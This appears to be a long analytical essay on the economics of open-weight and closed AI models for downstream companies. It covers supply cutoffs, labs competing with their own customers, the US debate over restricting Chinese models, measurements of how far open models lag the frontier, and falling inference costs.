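Products that depended on Fable 5 lost their model for nearly three weeks. A company with a router could send its requests to an older Claude model or to another lab and accept somewhat worse answers. A company running downloaded weights on its own servers would have been unaffected. The customers who lost access had been paying for it, so they didn't lose a subsidy, but they had carried a risk of interruption that the price per token doesn't show.

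When a lab releases a model only to vetted partners, it affects competition between the companies that build on its models. Suppose two companies sell support agents, and only one gets a new model in the month after its release. Both pay the same price per token, but the company with the new model can win customers with better answers while the other waits. The lab gives up no money to help that company, and whoever chooses the partners decides which company gets the head start.

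### Cutting off a customer

In June 2025 Anthropic unilaterally cut off most of the Claude supply to Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for about $3 billion. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that this was the main reason, saying it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also said that Anthropic was short of computing capacity.

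The American Bazaar reports that Windsurf's users could still reach one of the new models, Claude Sonnet 4, by connecting their own Anthropic accounts to Windsurf. This was awkward, and Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Cognition's Devin all appeared to have direct access to the new Claude models on the day they came out, so programmers who wanted Claude had a reason to leave Windsurf.

Windsurf had lost access because of OpenAI's planned purchase, which then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's leaders and paid for a licence to its technology, while Cognition took over the rest of the company, according to *Powers Realign in AI-Assisted Coding*.

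Anthropic kept supplying Microsoft even though Microsoft's Copilot competes with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool, so Kaplan's reason doesn't amount to a rule against supplying competitors. The decision about Windsurf seems to have depended on who would own Windsurf and how much capacity Anthropic had to spare. A downstream company can control neither, which is a good reason to keep a second supplier ready.

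### Selling the finished product

Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, four months before it cut off Windsurf, so it was already competing with a company it supplied. Google offers Gemini Code Assist and Gemini CLI, and Microsoft and Amazon have coding tools too. A lab that sells the finished product can fund research with revenue from both the model and the tool built around it.

Suppose a programmer pays a coding company $100 a month. The company spends $60 of that on tokens from a lab and $20 on staff and support, and keeps $20. If the lab's inference margin is 70%, it spends $18 answering the requests and has $42 left for research. The lab could instead sell the programmer its own tool for $100, also spending $20 on staff and support. The coding company could instead train a model from open weights, as Intercom did, and I assume that running it would cost a fifth as much as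 buying the lab's tokens.

| How the programmer is served | Lab keeps | Coding company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Company's tool, lab's model | $42 | $20 |
| Lab's tool, lab's model | $62 | nothing |
| Company's tool, company's own model | nothing | $68, before the cost of training |

If the programmer would otherwise have kept using the coding company's product with the lab's model, the lab gains $20 a month by selling its own tool. If the coding company was about to switch to its own model, the lab gains $62 a month. With a million such programmers, the lab would gain $240 million a year towards research in the first case and $744 million in the second. A lab therefore has more reason to compete with its customers when open-weight models are good, because those customers could soon stop buying its model anyway.

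The lab could also push the coding company out by cutting the price of its own product. At $80 a month, the lab keeps $42, the same as it earned from selling tokens. The coding company earns nothing at that price, because it still pays $60 for tokens and $20 for everything else. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. Below $80, the lab would earn less than it did as a supplier, so a deeper cut makes sense only if it expects to lose the coding company as a customer or to raise the price later.

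Flat-rate plans make it even harder for labs' customers to compete with them. A lab with a 70% margin on its API prices breaks even on a $200 subscriber who uses $667 of tokens at those prices. A coding company that bought the same tokens at list price and also charged $200 would lose $467 on that subscriber before paying its staff. Large buyers get discounts, which narrow the gap, but a company that buys tokens from a competitor still pays more than the competitor's own cost.

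In this situation the coding company's payments help to fund the models behind the tool it competes with. This isn't a cross-subsidy under the ACCC's tests, as long as the lab's tool earns at least what it adds to the lab's costs. But downstream companies can still help to fund the research behind a lab's own products.

Labs have reasons to limit how much they compete with their customers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage charges, some of them paid by companies that build on Claude. Those companies would be slow to buy from a lab that routinely undercut its customers. Labs also can't build every product. Brookings, an American think tank, describes Claude Code as a harness, the software around a model that fits it to a particular job. A closed lab will build only a few harnesses, while anyone can build one for an open-weight model. Coding is an attractive market for a lab because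 its own engineers are expert users. A lab has no such advantage in handling lost parcels for a web shop, where Intercom's connections and records matter more.

### The reasons labs give, and the replies

The simplest reason for a lab to keep a model's weights private is that it can't recover its research spending if hosts sell the model near marginal cost. Closed labs also want to stop distillation, though keeping the weights private doesn't prevent it. These arguments are sound but incomplete, and the usual reply is that some developers can earn the money elsewhere. For instance, Nvidia can pay for open models out of chip sales, but Anthropic has no such business.

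The safety argument for keeping weights private is that developers lose control of them once they publish them. Khawam (2026) concludes from this, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls can work only at particular points. A lab can refuse a dangerous request to its API and close the account behind it, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* adds that it takes little skill or money to train the safeguards out of an open model, and that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions without them. There are no shared standards for deciding what to release, so each developer makes that decision on everyone's behalf.

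Supporters of open weights concede much of this. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that hundreds of companies have signed, acknowledges that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories reply that people defending computer systems need models as good as the attackers', that more researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that thieves can break into closed labs too. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

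The Fable 5 episode supports both sides. One government order cut off every user of the model, which is the kind of failure the signatories have in mind. But the order took effect within a day, and no government could have withdrawn a downloaded model that turned out to be dangerous. I think the risk of interruption matters more for customer service. The ability to withdraw a model may matter more if it can find and exploit software weaknesses, but only while nobody has published an equally capable one.

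Labs have also closed things off for reasons other than safety. Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of who might own it, and redacted METR's evidence to avoid helping competitors. Supporters of open weights have commercial motives too. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that most companies backing the letter have business interests in open models, and that many want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI. Microsoft and Google, for instance, sell access to open models through their cloud services.

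Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes that every model, open or closed and wherever it comes from, pass tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control before companies can sell it. This has the advantage of judging a model by what it can do, but it would work less well for a model already on thousands of computers when it fails.

### OpenAI and Meta release weights again

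OpenAI was the first closed lab to return to sharing model weights. On August 5, 2025, it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019, in two sizes. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, notes that OpenAI kept its most valuable technology private. Other companies could now run an OpenAI model without paying OpenAI, but they still had to pay to use its best models.

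Mozilla wrote in September 2026 that a major American lab, which it didn't name, had returned to open weights in the previous six weeks. The lab was almost certainly Meta. On August 10 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, under Apache 2.0. It also promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, which it had launched as a closed model five days earlier, according to *Meta Reopens Its Models* (Patience, 2026). Zuckerberg published another essay on August 10, arguing that a few companies shouldn't control powerful AI.

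Meta distilled Glimmer from the closed Muse Spark, so it could give away the small model without giving away the large one. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) suggests that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April, two days before Muse Spark's launch, that Meta planned open versions of its new models.

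Meta kept its promise on October 15 by releasing Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters that uses 42 billion of them at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven services that sold access to it from the first day, so customers could expect the hosts to compete on price. The model's licence is stricter than Glimmer's, with "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use it for free, which implies that some will have to pay or negotiate. Meta had released a stronger closed model three days earlier, so its practice is now close to Alibaba's, with the best model closed and a slightly weaker one open. That gives downstream companies much of the benefit they had from Llama, as long as Meta keeps releasing new versions.

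### The debate over a ban

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the American government could have restricted downstream companies' access to models more than any one lab could. It considered doing so in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials discussed allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department also drafted rules based on its powers over supply chains. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these plans.

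Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. The model scored near the top of several tests at a much lower price than comparable American models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build K3, while continuing to defend open weights in general. American labs see such models as "essentially stolen goods", according to Albergotti's *Washington confronts China's open-source models* (2026).

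The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times account of a dispute over restrictions the White House was considering on Chinese AI developers. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic, both planning to go public, pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two labs would use the government to lock in their position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight" and thought it was mostly about money and market power.

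Microsoft organised the open letter, dated July 24, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories. They include chipmakers, cloud companies and model hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks AI, all of which sell more when models are free. DoorDash also signed, as did the coding-tool maker Replit and OpenClaw, whose users lost flat-rate access to Claude. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent.

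Google and OpenAI signed the letter later, but Anthropic is not listed as a signatory. OpenAI's signature can be consistent with its reported lobbying, because the letter never mentions China and a company could sign it while still wanting restrictions on Kimi. The letter also defends distillation as a common technique and asks lawmakers to address unlawful copying through narrow rules.

By early August the administration had decided not to restrict open models. Under its new framework, companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text explicitly does not restrict open models that developers have already released. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

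Under a ban on Chinese models, Airbnb and DoorDash would have had to pay for something they had been getting free, or rebuild their products on weaker models. American labs would have lost a cheap competitor and been able to charge more for routine work, and some of the extra money would have gone into research. Buyers would have paid more, including those who had never used a Chinese model. Brookings compares the likely effect to that of American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices.

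Narrower restrictions are still possible. As of mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). But a House bill introduced on October 1 would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that other companies have built on them. The Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. It would also cover "derivative models", which developers make by fine-tuning, distilling or merging the originals.

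Neither bill had become law by then. If the Senate's version passes, a company that built its product from Kimi, as Cursor did, could keep selling it to private customers but not to the Pentagon. A company that wants both markets would need to rebuild its product from an American model such as Muse Spark Open, or maintain two versions.

The government and American labs are also making it harder for Chinese developers to build new models. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that in November both were restricting the developers' access to chips and to American models. American companies could still use the Chinese models already released, but might have fewer new ones to download.

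## How long the benefit lasts

If every developer stopped sharing its work, downstream companies would keep the weights, papers and free software already released but would get no new ones.

Airbnb, for example, could go on summarising support cases with its current Qwen models for years. It would have to supply recent facts itself, since a model learns nothing new after training, and somebody would have to keep the software working on new chips. Otherwise the models would do the job as well as before. Airbnb would miss the improvements in next year's Qwen, and the value of those improvements depends on how fast closed models' lead grows.

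### How researchers measure the lag

Open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its researchers measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, they took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

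"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the test results, and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. If the open model's main score has to be higher, the lag is six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025), so by score alone it was at least five months behind. But its uncertainty range was 148.4 to 159.3, so the lenient rule could treat it as level with newer models.

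The lag has grown only slightly. Epoch AI found that it averaged three months and about 7 ECI points from January 2023 to October 2025. In 2026 it was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag tends to be longer in particular skills. In mid-2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open models trailed by four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months for cyber skills in October, and about seven for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

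### Turning months into task length

METR's measure of task length helps show buyers how much less an open model can do, which a lag in months does not. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR has each model attempt each task in a set about eight times and times people doing the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

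Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data in September 2026. The horizon of the best closed models doubled every 5.5 months, and open models reached the same horizons about 4.4 months later. Mozilla favours open-source AI, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The two numbers give the gap at any moment:

**gap in task length = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)**

A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.74. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, so the best open model at the time would have had a horizon of about 7 hours.

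Now suppose that nobody released any more open weights while closed models kept improving at the same rate. The lag would grow by one month every month:

| Length of the halt | Lag | Gap in task length | Closed horizon, if open models stay at 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 4.4 months | 1.74 times | 12 hours |
| 6 months | 10.4 months | 3.7 times | 26 hours |
| 12 months | 16.4 months | 7.9 times | 54 hours |
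| 24 months | 28.4 months | 36 times | 247 hours |

A one-year halt would therefore take open models from a little over half of closed models' horizon to about an eighth of it. The calculation assumes that every developer stops at once and that nobody improves the old weights, which companies would certainly try to do. Cursor's further training brought Kimi K2.5 close to much newer closed models at coding, although it took a lot of computing and wouldn't have helped with other work.

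Mozilla also found that the open models' horizon was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Extrapolations like this have a poor record. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) got the date in its title by extending a line through a single index until the lag reached zero, but warned that one index may not give the whole picture. In mid-October, Epoch AI still put open models six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

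### Why the lag may mislead buyers

Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Leading labs also don't always release their most capable models, and the index leaves out models that outsiders can't test.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Mozilla reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% at finding several scattered facts in a million tokens of text, against 41% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On an expert-graded test of professional work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. But Kimi K3 did better than the closed models in most areas of website coding.

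Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on their own combination of tests. They still prefer Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better tools around it and partly because tests are an imperfect guide to real work.

The measured lag can also exaggerate the difference a buyer would notice. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models it tested, so it probably underestimated them slightly. If two models do a job reliably, a buyer gains nothing extra from the better one. On cyber tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

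At the other extreme, a job may be too hard for either model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November trial of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, so a company that wanted to automate such work would have had to wait, whichever model it used.

### Old capabilities get cheap quickly

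Downstream companies can also get cheap access to older capabilities without using open weights. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of maths, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a hard science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent a question, 725 times less.

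Costs fall fastest when a capability is new. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that costs initially fall 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a lab can charge a premium for a short time before competition and better technology remove it.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices for a given performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year. In another, the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one maths test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. The rate is uncertain, and it may be slower for long jobs that people have to check. These figures also measure what customers pay, not what providers spend, so they could have fallen partly because investors were covering losses. Anthropic's accounts make that unlikely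 to be the main reason in 2026, at least for its API.

Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, concludes that open models threaten closed labs less than they seem to, because the labs' own models keep getting cheaper at any given level of performance. This fall in cost also matters for what a halt would do. Intercom's Apex costs about a fifth as much to run as a frontier model. If the cost of matching that frontier model's performance fell 13-fold a year, then after seven or eight months a closed model could do the same work as cheaply as Apex.

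Intercom could still run Apex, but without a newer base model, building Apex would have saved the company little. Better chips and software would also make the old weights cheaper to run, though their cost would probably fall more slowly than the cost of AI overall. Roodman and Bye find that AI is getting cheaper six times faster than computing, which means that much of the fall in AI's cost must come from better models.

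Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a home graphics card lagged the frontier by a year or less. Under those conditions, a company can hardly keep an advantage by selling a fixed level of ability, but the conditions last only if somebody keeps releasing small models. If the releases stopped, many downstream companies would hardly notice, since they could buy the same capability from a lab at a low price. However, they would depend more on the labs, and the labs would have one less reason to keep prices low.

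### What could widen the lag

Closed labs' largest advantage is compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI's lead was larger. Epoch AI thinks the gap in overall compute budgets has stayed roughly constant, which may be why the lag has too.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5 took about 11 times as much computing as training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out just under six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, compared with GPT-5's 150.0. This suggests that a lab with about a tenth of the compute could nearly match a frontier model, but only after a delay.

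The compute gap may now be growing. According to Epoch AI's November figures, Anthropic's compute spending is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Huawei's large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. If the leaders' compute quadrupled each year while their followers' doubled, a tenfold gap would become fortyfold in two years. Chinese labs can still rent computers abroad or smuggle chips, but Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

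Faster research inside the closed labs could widen the lag even if the compute gap stayed the same. METR found that progress at Anthropic had become roughly twice as fast, based on scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The central estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guesses that AI assistance causes about 80% of the present speed-up.

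The estimate depends on how METR analyses the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices, and 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Earlier scores may have understated the ability of Anthropic's models, making its recent progress look too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models less for tests than its rivals do. The tests mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

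Faster progress widens the gap in ability even when the lag in months doesn't change. If the closed models' horizon doubled every 2.75 months and open models stayed 4.4 months behind, closed models would handle tasks 3 times as long as open models could, instead of 1.74 times. A one-year halt at that speed, starting from the present gap, would leave open models behind by a factor of 36, as much as a two-year halt at the old speed. Mozilla's 5.5-month doubling time may already include some of the acceleration, so these figures are closer to a worst case than a forecast.

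Followers can also use AI to speed up their research, by paying for a lab's API or running open models. But they can't buy a lab's unreleased models, and they have fewer chips to run assistants on. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, 114 days passed before it released Fable. Anthropic's researchers could have worked with the stronger model throughout that time. If labs hold back their best models for longer, rivals will also find it harder to distil them.

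### What could keep it short

Epoch AI found that the ECI grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the previous two years, but the lag barely changed. The speed-up roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and other labs could copy the method within months. They may find it harder to copy an acceleration that comes from better AI assistants and more chips, so the earlier episode is only modest reassurance that the lag would hold steady again.

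Cloutier and colleagues think copying is getting faster. They divided recent history into eras, each beginning when a lab introduced a new kind of model, and measured how long open models took to match the first closed one. Open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. By their reckoning, the time has halved with each era.

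Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the result depends on the choice of first model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. A follower that matches the first model of an era may also still trail the best one available by then. In the era of agents, OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average, so a follower that needs 4.8 months is typically two or three releases behind.

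There is also a limit to how much copying alone can shorten the lag. Epoch AI points out that even a lab that understood a rival's method on release day would have to train a new model, which might take three months. A four-month lag leaves very little time for experiments, so some followers must have started work before they saw the leader's results.

So many developers release model weights that a complete halt is unlikely. When one stops, the others get more attention, which gives them a reason to continue. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had been committed to closed models but released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success. Chinese labs with few foreign customers still gain recruits and publicity from openness, and Meta has resumed releasing weights.

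Open developers may still withhold their best models, as Alibaba already does, or charge more. Mozilla reports that in August DeepSeek raised the price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, the first such increase by an open developer. Open models seem more likely to fall slowly further behind the frontier labs' models than to stop advancing or catch up.

### Which products need the newest models

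Coding agents depend heavily on a steady supply of new models. Their users give them long tasks, quickly notice when a competitor's tool finishes more of them, and can switch in an afternoon. After a one-year halt, a coding company with only old weights would be selling an agent that can complete 7-hour tasks against one that can complete 54-hour tasks. To keep up, it would have to buy access to a newer model from a lab, which may well sell its own coding tool.

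Security products have another reason to stay current, because attackers improve too. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 per attack. A defender using last year's model would face attackers using this year's, open or closed. Research assistants that read very long documents also need new models, at least until open ones get better at finding facts scattered through a text.

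Much other work means running a good-enough model many times. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* gives the examples of reading every scientific paper on a topic and checking every contract. Sorting messages, translating product descriptions and summarising support calls are similar. These jobs take a person minutes, well within the task length that models anyone can already download can handle, and the companies that do them care mostly about price.

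Old models aren't always good enough for short tasks, though. METR's time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and no shop would accept that failure rate from a support agent. An agent like Fin has to be right nearly every time it answers and pass the other conversations to a person, so better models can help it even when conversations are brief. For example, an old model might resolve 60% of conversations and a new one 75%. Once models resolve almost all the conversations that don't need a person, further improvements add little.

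Competition can make a product depend on new models even when its customers were satisfied before. A support company that keeps the 60% model performs as well as it did last year, but it will lose shops to a rival that offers 75%. Internal tools don't face this competition, so AT&T can keep using an old open model for a routine task as long as it works, and send only the difficult requests to a lab.
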